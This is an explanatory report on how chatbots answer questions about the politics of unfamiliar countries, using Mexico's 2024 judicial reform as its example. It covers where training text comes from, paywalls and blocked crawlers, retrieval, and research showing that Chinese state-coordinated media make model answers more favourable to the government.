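# Using Language Models to Learn About the Domestic Politics of Unfamiliar Countries

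## How a language model answers a question about a country's politics

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with such a model, and most can also search the web. People ask them political questions, such as who is ahead in an election, what a party stands for, or why crowds have gathered in a capital. People often ask about their own country, but sometimes the asker is an outside reader, someone who does not follow the politics of the country in question or read its press.

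A reader in Norway who has seen a headline about Mexican judges might ask a language model, "Why did Mexico reform its judiciary, and does the reform endanger democracy?" The headline concerns a constitutional amendment of September 2024 that introduced popular elections for all federal judges, as International IDEA explained in *Judicial reform ushers in new era of popularly elected judges* (2024). Within seconds, the model produces several paragraphs of fluent prose. Their content can come from three sources: pretraining, post-training and retrieval.

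### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Developers first collect an enormous set of documents, mostly web pages, to use as training text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in this text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. No step in pretraining checks whether a sentence is true. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. It retains facts about Mexico to the extent that they helped it predict sentences about Mexico.

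That sum explains much of why models do badly on little-covered countries. Every document adds its own terms, so a country that appears in few documents has little effect on the parameters, and a model can be badly wrong about it while its overall score barely changes. In *Web search in Latin America*, an audit of the news sources that chatbots and search engines return, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe training text as heavily skewed toward the Global North. The shortage is presumably milder for Mexico than for Haiti, both among the nine countries in the audit. Where text about a country is scarce, a model can fall back on patterns from better-covered places. Much English prose about supreme courts concerns the American one, whose justices serve for life, and a model with few Mexican examples may well say that Mexico's justices do too, although their term is twelve years under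 the 2024 amendment.

Pretraining also stops at a date, the knowledge cutoff, so it teaches the model nothing about later events. Even when a change came before the cutoff, the model may give outdated information. The Mexican Supreme Court had eleven members for some three decades before the reform reduced it to nine, a change described in a state legislature's minutes on the amendment (Congreso de Guerrero, 2024). Documents that give the number as eleven must greatly outnumber those that give it as nine, so a model whose training text runs well past 2024 may still give the old figure.

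A base model that receives the Norwegian reader's question might continue with four more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers supply example answers, collect ratings of the model's outputs from people or other models, and adjust the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Many also write rules, such as requiring answers on political controversies to present several positions. Post-training usually adds few facts about any particular country. It mostly affects how long answers are, how firmly they are worded, and how readily the model takes a side or admits ignorance.

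A rater who has never followed Mexican politics can tell that an answer is clear and polite but not that it names the wrong tribunal, and so may well rate a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. Rules that suit one country can also work badly in another. An instruction to give both sides suits a country with two large parties. In the Mexican dispute, a government with a large majority faces a loose collection of opposition legislators, jurists and foreign observers, and the instruction doesn't specify whose views count as a side.

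Retrieval means searching for documents and supplying them to the model before it writes its answer. According to Kerche and colleagues, language models do not index the web themselves. They can break a user's question into several searches, which typically go to an ordinary search engine, and may then reorder or filter the ranked results before answering. The documents inform only that answer and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Retrieval is the only one of the three that can supply last week's events, and it can give the model the exact wording of a law. It can also fail at every step. An English query may miss the Spanish-language press, the search engine may rank a foreign wire story above a Mexican court reporter's article, and the top-ranked page may be two years old.

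*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a chatbot's accuracy can depend on web search. Over fourteen days in February 2026, the study put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots, using same-day BBC reports in six languages. In a comparison with search switched on and off, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would have scored 20%. Models answering from memory therefore did far better than chance on events after their training had ended, apparently by inferring which option was plausible. This helps on a multiple-choice test, but it is a hazard in a written answer, where a plausible inference can read just like a reported fact.

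When search was on, over 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong page or no relevant page. Given a correct source, the models almost always extracted the correct answer. Working across languages seems to be a smaller problem. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and others in which leaving documents untranslated lowered models' success on specific questions by about four percentage points. So for a country with little coverage, the main worry is whether a good page exists and whether the search finds it. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the BBC is a favourable case on both counts, since search engines index it well.

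### One question, four kinds of claim

A good answer to the Mexican question has to include very different kinds of claims, and each kind needs different evidence to show that it is accurate.

Some claims in a chatbot's answer are facts tied to dates, such as when the amendment took effect, when Mexicans first voted for judges, and when they will next do so. These can be checked against an official record, as long as the checker also notes the day the chatbot answered. The first vote took place on 1 June 2025, with turnout of about 13%, according to International IDEA's *First judicial elections take place, but voter turnout is low* (2025). The next was due in 2027 until Mexico's official gazette published a further amendment on 2 June 2026, the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (2026), which moved the vote to the first Sunday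 of June 2028. A chatbot that answered "2027" was therefore right on 1 June 2026 but wrong by 3 June. According to Ruiz Rubio's *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028* (2026), an explainer for the newspaper Diario de Yucatán, the vote was moved to keep it from coinciding with the 2027 midterm elections.

Other claims describe a formal institution, meaning what the law prescribes. The test is the legal text in force, and an answer can be partly right. Under the original amendment, the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024), voters choose nine justices from candidates nominated by the president, Congress and the Supreme Court, and the Court sits only in plenary, with all its members together. The 2026 decree keeps the nine justices but also allows the Court to work in two sections if the plenary approves. An answer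 that describes a plenary-only court matches the 2024 text but is out of date. A grader has to know which version applies and mark the number of justices separately from how they sit.

Answering the "why" in the question requires an account of how power works in practice, which no gazette contains. The government said the reform was meant to root out corruption in the courts, according to an Associated Press story carried by LatestLY, *Election observers at the OAS voice serious concerns* (2025). *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever judicial elections* (2025), in Mexico News Daily, gives a rival explanation, that former president Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who proposed the reform, was angry at rulings against his flagship projects. Both may be true, and motives are rarely documented well enough to settle the matter.

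The election itself shows the gap between law and practice. The 2024 decree forbids political parties and public officials to campaign for or against any judicial candidate, so an answer based on the legal text alone could correctly report that parties have no role. But observers from the Organization of American States (OAS) warned that people had handed voters "acordeones" (cheat sheets for the ballot), that the executive's own evaluation committee had proposed the winners, and that nothing guaranteed the new judiciary's independence, according to a Supreme Court press digest of six newspapers' coverage (SCJN, 2025). Testing an answer on this point means comparing it with the accounts of several observers who had access to the events and different reasons for watching them. It also means checking for omissions, because an answer with no false sentences can still give the Norwegian reader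 the wrong idea of who chose the judges.

Whether the reform endangers democracy is disputed. Riviera Maya News's *Sheinbaum claims Mexico is most democratic country in the world* reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum made this claim and cited the Supreme Court elections as her main evidence. The article contrasts her claim with the 2026 report of V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project in which country experts rate political institutions on fixed scales. V-Dem classes Mexico as an "electoral autocracy", a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democratic standards, and names the judicial reform as the main driver of the decline. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* calls Mexico a "gray" electoral autocracy, V-Dem's term for a case near the boundary between categories.

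The president and her critics draw opposite conclusions from the same event, and much of their disagreement is over what democracy is. If it is the people's power to choose those who govern them, electing judges extends it. If it also requires courts that can rule against a majority, a vote that fills the courts with the majority's candidates weakens it. Evidence can narrow the factual disputes about how independent the old courts were and how the new ones will rule, but it can't settle which definition to use. A fair test of a model's answer is whether it reports the main positions accurately, says who holds them and on what grounds, and makes clear which idea of democracy each relies on. Agreement with V-Dem is a narrower measure because it shows only how close a model comes to one group of experts.

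Published accuracy scores mostly cover the easier kinds of claim. Suzgun and colleagues wrote questions about quotes, figures, names and places because their answers can be checked. A chatbot that scores 95% on such a test could still give a poor account of who controls the Mexican courts.

### When the chatbot is the first source

A first source is the one a person consults before having anything to compare it with. A chatbot is seldom a Mexico City resident's first source on Mexican politics. In June 2025, a resident could have seen how empty the polling station was, held one of the cheat sheets, or heard two colleagues argue about the vote. Most residents would also know roughly which newspapers favour the government, so an answer that left all this out would look odd to them.

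Local knowledge has limits. The OAS mission reported a "widespread lack of awareness" among Mexican voters about what they were voting for and who the candidates were, according to Newsday's *Election observers voice serious concerns about Mexico's contentious judicial elections* (2025). Many Mexicans could not have said how many justices the Court has. But residents have their own experience to compare an answer with, which helps most with claims about how power works in practice, because official documents can't settle those. An outside reader can look up a date or a decree with some effort, but to judge whether the account of the cheat sheets is fair, they would need to know which observers to trust, which is part of what they were trying to learn.

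Unfamiliarity with a country affects how readers phrase a question as well as how they interpret the answer. People new to a subject are more likely to build a false premise into a question. For example, "Which party's judges won?" assumes that parties nominate the candidates. Suzgun and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell from 88–96% on well-formed questions to 19–70% on questions with subtle false premises. A resident might notice when the reply accepts the mistake, but an outside reader who made it in good faith will probably take the reply as confirmation.

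### How many people ask

The best international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). In its survey, 10% of people across 48 countries use AI chatbots for news each week, the figure Kerche and colleagues quote, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest, and is more common among people with a strong interest in news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, and 24% say they use them because a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. That 24% comes closest to treating the chatbot as a first source, and makes up roughly 2% of everyone surveyed.

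Few people go on to check the original source. In 27 of the countries, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. The click-through figure for search engines is 19%. Respondents reported their own habits, so they may overstate how often they click through.

In the United States, Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) found that 4% of adults often get news from chatbots, another 15% sometimes do, and 61% never do. Interviews by CNTI in the United States and India suggest that people who follow the news with chatbots add them to their existing news habits rather than replacing those habits. This is somewhat reassuring when people ask about their own country's politics, but less so when someone who otherwise follows only Norwegian news asks about Mexico.

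None of these surveys separates questions about foreign countries from questions about the respondent's own. Studies specifically about politics tend to concern an election at home. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found that 15% of registered US voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* examined people in Britain around a general election there. The closest evidence in the Reuters Institute data is that 33% of those who use chatbots for news do so partly to translate it into their preferred language. Some of them must be reading about other countries, though others may be migrants following the country they live in or the one they left. Surveys about "news" may also miss the Norwegian reader, who might not count asking for the background to a two-year-old constitutional amendment as getting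 the news.

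## Which countries and authors the training text comes from

When a model answers the Norwegian reader from memory, its account of the Mexican courts comes from documents that people wrote in particular places for particular readers. Critics often call this training text American or Western. That label can refer to the language of a page, the country where its server is located, the country where its author lives, or the country it describes.

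A web page's server, author and subject can be in three different countries. For example, a London newspaper might publish an article in English about a Nigerian election. If the newspaper rents servers from an American company, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) may fetch the page from a data centre in Virginia. The reporter may live in Lagos or London, or may cover a dozen countries from Nairobi. One researcher could correctly count the article as American, another as British and another as Nigerian. A column on the same election in a Lagos daily might have the same language, server location and subject, and differ only in where the writer lives and whom the column is for. An outside reader would most want to know about those differences, but researchers have measured them least.

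### Language

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly downloads billions of public web pages and lets anyone use them. Developers of the leading commercial models do not disclose their training text, but the available evidence suggests that Common Crawl is the largest component, according to *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025). The paper quotes figures for a crawl from late 2025, in which English made up 42.08% of the content and Russian, the second most common language, 6.48%. Portuguese accounts for about 2% of the pages in a typical crawl, according to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025).

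These shares come from software that estimates the language of each page. According to Common Crawl, the software can recognise 160 languages, so it must skip or mislabel pages in any other. The shares also depend on which pages the crawler visits, and other ways of counting give quite different results. W3Techs (2026), which counts websites rather than pages, found English on 49.7% of sites at the end of June 2026. OBDILCI (2022), an observatory of languages on the internet, put Chinese first with 21.6% of web content and English second with 19.6%. Because these estimates differ so much, Common Crawl's shares are best taken as describing Common Crawl rather than the web.

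Developers then decide how much of each language to use. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collect disclosures that English made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2. Both models are old, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix for current ones. For a question about Mexico, the developers' choice may matter more than the mix of languages on the web, because it determines how much of the Spanish-language press the model is trained on.

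A page's language is also only a rough guide to the country it comes from. Pages with .ru addresses made up 4.28% of those that Common Crawl gathered in 2025, while Russian-language pages made up 6.48% of its late-2025 crawl. Even if every .ru page were in Russian, roughly a third of the Russian-language pages would have addresses with other endings, such as .com or that of a neighbouring country.

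### Servers and web addresses

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, an English-only collection that Google researchers made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. The paper took a random sample of 175,000 web addresses from C4 and located their servers using a database that matches internet addresses to countries. It reported the widely quoted figure that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States.

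Dodge and colleagues reported the figures for other English-speaking countries as percentages of the United States' count. India had 3.4% as many URLs as the United States, which would be about 1.7% of the sample, though San Martín gives India 3.4% of C4's content. Nigeria had 0.03% as many as the United States, or about 27 pages out of 175,000.

Nigerians surely wrote more of C4 than that. A Lagos newspaper that rents space in an American data centre counts as American in this audit. Large websites also keep copies in several countries and send each visitor to the nearest, so researchers who look up an address from an American office may well reach an American copy. Both problems probably inflate the American share, though we can't tell from the audit by how much. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) repeated the exercise, with the same weakness, on 100,000 addresses from each of five collections.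 It again placed most pages in the United States and most of the rest in other English-speaking countries.

The ending of a web address is another clue, and the most up-to-date one. Common Crawl publishes a yearly table that assigns endings to continents where it can. In 2026 European endings made up 29.70% of pages, Asian ones 8.89%, South American ones 2.97% (up from 0.42% in 2013) and African ones 0.61% (up from 0.19%). Another 44.95% of pages used .com or .net, which Common Crawl does not assign to any region. The method works badly for countries whose publishers mostly use .com, which is why North America gets only 1.59%. It works better for countries where most newspapers use the national ending, but an outside reader can't easily tell which countries those are.

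### Authors

Web pages seldom record where their authors live. Dodge and colleagues give this as a reason that documentation of web text usually leaves authors out. San Martín notes that no data exist on the geographic origin of the texts in Common Crawl. Two studies offer indirect evidence of where web text comes from.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced nearly 4,000 public datasets to the organisations that created them. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the content. Those in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text, and the imbalance had not improved significantly since 2013. The text part of the audit covers post-training datasets, and it records where the organisation that assembled each dataset is based, regardless of who wrote the text. The 0.2% is therefore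 not a measure of the web text that models are trained on, although people often cite it as one.

The audit assigns each dataset to the continent of the group that built it. Its figure therefore differs from the share of "South American-originated data", which is how Almeida and colleagues cite it. Their own corpus of 116 million Portuguese-language documents would count as South American because a Brazilian group built it, including any pages written by people in Portugal or Angola. A collection of Brazilian court rulings built by a Seattle institute would count as North American.

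Nayeem and Rafiei looked at spelling and usage instead. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted how often each form occurred in six pretraining collections. They also scored longer phrases by comparing how common each is in American and British books. American usage was more common in all six collections, with a share of 72% to 80% on the phrase measure. The American share was 74% in C4 and 72% in a 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia.

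The phrase measure is good at detecting house style but poor at detecting where an author lives. When Nayeem and Rafiei tested it on articles from HuffPost's US section and the BBC's England section, it told them apart 93% of the time. But a Filipino journalist trained in American English counts as American, and so does a Mexican academic whose American publisher changed "colour" to "color". Indians, Nigerians and Australians all count as British. The measure therefore shows only that the share of authors living in Britain is smaller than the quarter or so who follow British usage.

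### The country described

How much text is about a country is a separate question from where the text comes from, since a model could learn about Mexico from an American newspaper or about the United States from a Mexican one. The most direct counts cover image captions, which are short and easy to match to a place. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States was the most frequently named country in four caption collections, with 14% to 21% of the captions that could be matched to any country. That is several times the American share of the world's population but much less than the share of C4 that comes from American servers, which is half. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but it fits the suspicion that American servers hold a great deal of text about other places.

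Text in a given language tends to be about the countries where that language is spoken. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represent African and South American countries. In Japanese captions, the most common country was Japan. If the same holds for political writing, a developer who adds Spanish text to a model's training data adds text about Mexico in particular. Captions are weak evidence for that conclusion, since people photograph scenery more often than political institutions.

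The evidence for ordinary text is less direct. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, which its developers usually build from the most frequent strings in a sample of text. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) checked which of the world's 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people appear as whole words in models' vocabularies. The vocabulary of BERT, an early Google model, includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Across ten models and several tests, the paper found Western countries over-represented and several African, Eastern European and Middle Eastern regions under-represented.

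The vocabulary test is crude because developers may build the vocabulary from different text than they train the model on, and because some city names, such as Nice and Reading, are also common English words. The study also used English names and models that are now several generations old. Its results are some evidence that training text favors Western places in general, but they are too rough to show whether it covers Mexico better than Haiti.

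### Who writes about a country for readers elsewhere

English accounts of the Mexican reform come from news agencies, from international bodies such as the OAS, from V-Dem's researchers and from English-language outlets inside Mexico. Volunteers, who may live anywhere, write the Wikipedia articles, and Mexicans abroad write columns and blog posts.

These writers know different things and leave out different things. A news agency writes for editors in a hundred countries, so it cannot assume that anyone has heard of Mexico's electoral tribunal. An international organisation measures a vote against its own standards. An emigrant may know the parties well, but only as they were ten years ago. The country's English-language press often serves foreign residents, investors and diplomats, who may care more about contract law than about local patronage. This is reasoning from incentives, and no audit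 has measured how much of the training text each group wrote.

Some partial counts exist. Dodge and colleagues found Wikipedia, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera among the 25 websites that supplied the most text to C4. The largest was Google's collection of patents. The Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* cites a breakdown in which "News and Media" made up 13% of C4's text, but that category also included Wikipedia, the document-sharing site Scribd and the book-review site Goodreads.

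Wikipedia does not require its editors to say where they live, so, as with the rest of the web, it is hard to tell which countries its text comes from. Its coverage is easier to study. Decoupes and colleagues, citing work by Hecht and Stephens from 2014, describe an imbalance in Wikipedia and the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap that favours urban, affluent and English-speaking regions. Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage are likely to carry over into models because developers use it heavily. Longpre and colleagues found that encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supply more than a trillion tokens of the post-training text they audited.

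Governments are the one group of authors that researchers have counted across most of the world. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of filtered Common Crawl pages, for state and public media. The category runs from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets whose content a government controls. A selection of countries shows who publishes for readers elsewhere:

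| Country | State and public media pages in English | Pages in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.7 million | 208,000 |
| Russia | 8.26 million | 6.22 million |
| Qatar | 3.58 million | 803,000 |
| China | 2.35 million | 419,000 |
| Turkey | 2.3 million | 3.42 million |
| Germany | 1.02 million | 2.49 million |
| Hungary | 293,000 | 1.53 million |
| Poland | 109,000 | 2.34 million |
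| Norway | 2,091 | 692,000 |

The open collections contain hundreds of thousands of pages from Norway's free and independent public media, but almost none are in English. A Mexican who asks about Norwegian politics in English, using a model trained mainly on English, would therefore get answers based largely on other sources. Russia, by contrast, has more pages in English than in all other languages combined.

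The number of pages from state-controlled outlets depends more on a government's budget and aims than on how much outsiders want to know. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets more closely, using 215,984 English-language articles from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics appeared only in the Russian articles, which covered international affairs broadly, including the Libyan civil war. The Ukrainian articles were mostly about Ukraine. An English-language collection like this one would therefore include a lot of Russian material on third countries but little Ukrainian material on anywhere except Ukraine.

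Western governments also write about other countries. About 9 million of the American pages come from the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. These broadcasters exist to report to audiences abroad, often about places where the domestic press cannot report freely. By this count, they account for slightly more of the collection's English pages than all of Russia's state media.

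State and public media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages, depending on the year, and the study did not calculate their share of news. Countries whose state media mostly broadcast on radio and television, such as India, barely appear. The totals also include repeats, because FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. An article that stays online for years can therefore enter the collection many times. Removing the repeats would cut the study's 118 million pages to 58 million. A model trains on every copy, so a free article that stays at the same address has more influence than one that soon disappears behind a paywall.

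This evidence only partly supports the common complaint that models learn about other countries from "Western commentary". Researchers have measured that English is the largest language in Common Crawl, that most pages in several older English collections were hosted on American servers, that American usage is more common than British, and that North American and European organisations made most public post-training text. The claim that people in Western countries wrote most of the text about any particular country is inferred rather than measured.

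The inference is shaky because a country's share of all the text is weak evidence of its share of the text on one subject. For example, a collection of 10,000 pages might include 5,000 by Americans and 40 by Nigerians. If one in 500 of the American pages and half of the Nigerian pages are about Nigeria, Nigerians wrote 20 of the 30 pages about their own country, leaving other authors aside. If one in 100 of the American pages is about Nigeria, Nigerians wrote 20 of 70. The share therefore depends on how often Americans write about Nigeria, which none of these audits measured. The claim that the text is commentary is also an inference, because the audits do not separate opinion from reporting.

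FineWeb is open to anyone, so a researcher could answer the question by sampling a thousand of its pages that mention Mexico's Supreme Court. For each page, they could record the outlet, the writer if there is a byline, and whether it is news or opinion. The results would apply to FineWeb and only suggest what is in the training text of commercial models.

### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

Publishers also affect what enters the training text. A crawler with no subscription usually receives at most the headline and opening lines of a paywalled article. A website can also list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Some companies run separate crawlers for training and live search, so a publisher can refuse one and admit the other. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) describes how OpenAI uses GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User for live search.

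Many large publishers block AI crawlers, but few small ones do. The Reuters Institute examined the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 79% of those in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 20% in both Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked them most often, followed by broadcasters and then outlets that began online.

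More recent counts use different samples but show the same divide. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* found that only nine of the 50 biggest news sites allowed Common Crawl's crawler, while 24 allowed ChatGPT-User. *The Protocol Gap* found that just 7.2% of Brazilian news sites blocked any AI crawler in November 2025. For South Africa, *‘Extraction without compensation’* (Davis, 2026) put the figure at 30.4% of 263 sites. Most of the South African sites that blocked crawlers belonged to large publishers, while community outlets and those publishing in local languages often remained open. Some had little choice, because a publisher that wants to stay out of Google's AI summaries may also have to give up its place in ordinary search results.

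If American newspapers block AI crawlers and Mexican ones don't, Mexican sources will make up a larger share of the new training text about Mexico, which could help an outside reader. But many of the publishers that still allow crawlers have little interest in accuracy. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared sites that had a robots.txt file and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

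State media also tend to stay open to crawlers, since they are usually free to read and their owners want an audience. Li and colleagues used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to divide state and public media outlets into controlled and independent. Controlled outlets' share of the group's English pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. An early jump, in 2016, came from growth in controlled outlets' pages. The last and steepest jump, which began in late 2024, came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers, as their page counts fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets changed far less.

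The 93% figure is partly the result of a change in ratings. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%. The count excludes private newspapers, so it does not show that governments now write most of the news in training text. State and public media together had fallen to 0.19% of English pages by 2025.

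No one has measured how much blocking has changed what commercial models learn. *Consent in Crisis* reports that some AI developers have been accused of ignoring robots.txt, and a few publishers have sold access to their articles. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove the pages it has already collected. *Consent in Crisis* estimated that about 5% of the text in C4 and similar collections came under new restrictions within a year, and warned that training text would shift toward older material. If an American newspaper blocked crawlers in 2023, for example, the archive may contain years of its articles about the Mexican Supreme Court but none about the court since its reform.

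## How state-controlled media affect what models say

Page counts show what a model could have learned from state media, but not whether this changes its answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) traces the influence from government scripts to chatbot answers in six studies.

Five of the six concern China, where researchers can trace particular sentences to the government. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies give newspapers scripted articles to print. An earlier project had identified 530,694 of these among about 10 million articles that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and shows users approved news. The team calls both sets state-coordinated media, meaning news that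 a government has scripted or selected for publication, whoever publishes it. It avoids the word "propaganda" because people often use it to attack media they oppose.

### State-coordinated text in training data

The team first looked for this material in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text drawn from Common Crawl. They compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles and scored the overlap from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of document-article pairs. Even among pairs scoring just above 0.2, each assistant judged that at least 85% involved copying, either from one text to the other or from a shared source.

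More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the leader or institution. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Others were on the websites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most of the matching documents shared passages with a state-coordinated article rather than reprinting all of it, and the team thinks this overlap comes mainly from official wording spreading across the Chinese internet. Counting only state outlets' own pages, as Li and colleagues did, would miss most of this copied text. Those pages can still be a large share of the data for a language with little text online, and Li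 and colleagues put state media at 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues' summary for general readers in Good Authority, says state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set. That ratio includes state text copied onto any website, but only the Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the team also counted copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites, the ratio fell to about 12.

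A match does not show how the words are used on a page. For example, a newspaper outside China could match because it quotes a party statement to criticise it. The method also misses most of the ways a government shapes the press, including censorship that keeps articles from being written. Nor can it show what is in the undisclosed training text of ChatGPT or Claude.

The team therefore tested whether commercial models had memorised any of the same material. Models can sometimes recite text that appeared many times in their training. The team gave each model the first ten words of 2,000 twenty-word phrases, 1,000 typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real ending.

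Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. One model, given an opening about Xi Jinping Thought, supplied the exact slogans that follow, including the "four confidences" and the "two upholds".

A model can complete a phrase because its wording is predictable, but the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, which included website disclaimers. In a sample of Chinese web pages, 44% of the ordinary phrases' openings had only one possible ending, compared with 6.47% for the state phrases. The models also completed some three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training text. A completed phrase doesn't show where the model learned it, though, and a model that can recite a slogan may not express the slogan's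 view when answering a question.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, someone has to train a model on it. Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so the team used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

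- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated text removed.

The team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They gave each copy the same brief post-training in English, then asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had the same post-training but no extra documents, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the extra documents made no difference, GPT-4o would pick each model's answer about half the time.

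After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. General web pages had the smallest effect, other state-controlled news a larger one and scripted news the largest. State-controlled news therefore has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese text, and government scripts add to it even when the broad topics are the same. However, the topics were matched only loosely, using categories as wide as "local politics".

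The team's main example is a question an outside reader might well ask. These are the answers after 64,000 extra documents, translated from Chinese and shortened:

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a "hybrid" political system |
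| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy" |

Other examples are less clear. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, the model trained on other state-controlled news said they are, but added that the government may influence the results. The model trained on general web pages called them fair without reservation and wrongly described the electoral system as multi-party. An answer can become more favourable by adding a real achievement or a falsehood, and the judge's choice does not show which. None of the six studies measures accuracy.

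The experiment also differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. Text from late in training tends to influence a model more, and the scripted news came last in pretraining, whereas in commercial training it would be mixed in with everything else. The effect shrank when the team did the post-training in Chinese instead of English. The 80% figure measures how often the retrained model's answer was more favourable, with little indication of how much more favourable it was.

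The pattern held when the team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, a newer model. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages. The effects were largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and smaller in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state-coordinated media, they should be more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. To test this, researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They then translated the answers so that raters saw each pair in a single language and did not know which answer was originally in Chinese.

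Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose which answer was more favourable to the country, leader or institution in the question. They picked the Chinese-language answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Within that second figure, some questions about other countries drew clearly more favourable answers in Chinese and others clearly less favourable ones, and the two roughly cancelled out. A larger test with model judges suggests which countries were involved. Several models gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, but showed no clear difference between the languages on questions about the United States and Britain.

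In the same test, the Chinese-language answer about China was the more favourable one 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The more capable model had the higher percentage in both the GPT and Claude pairs, though two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers, but correcting their choices against a sample of human judgments barely changed the results.

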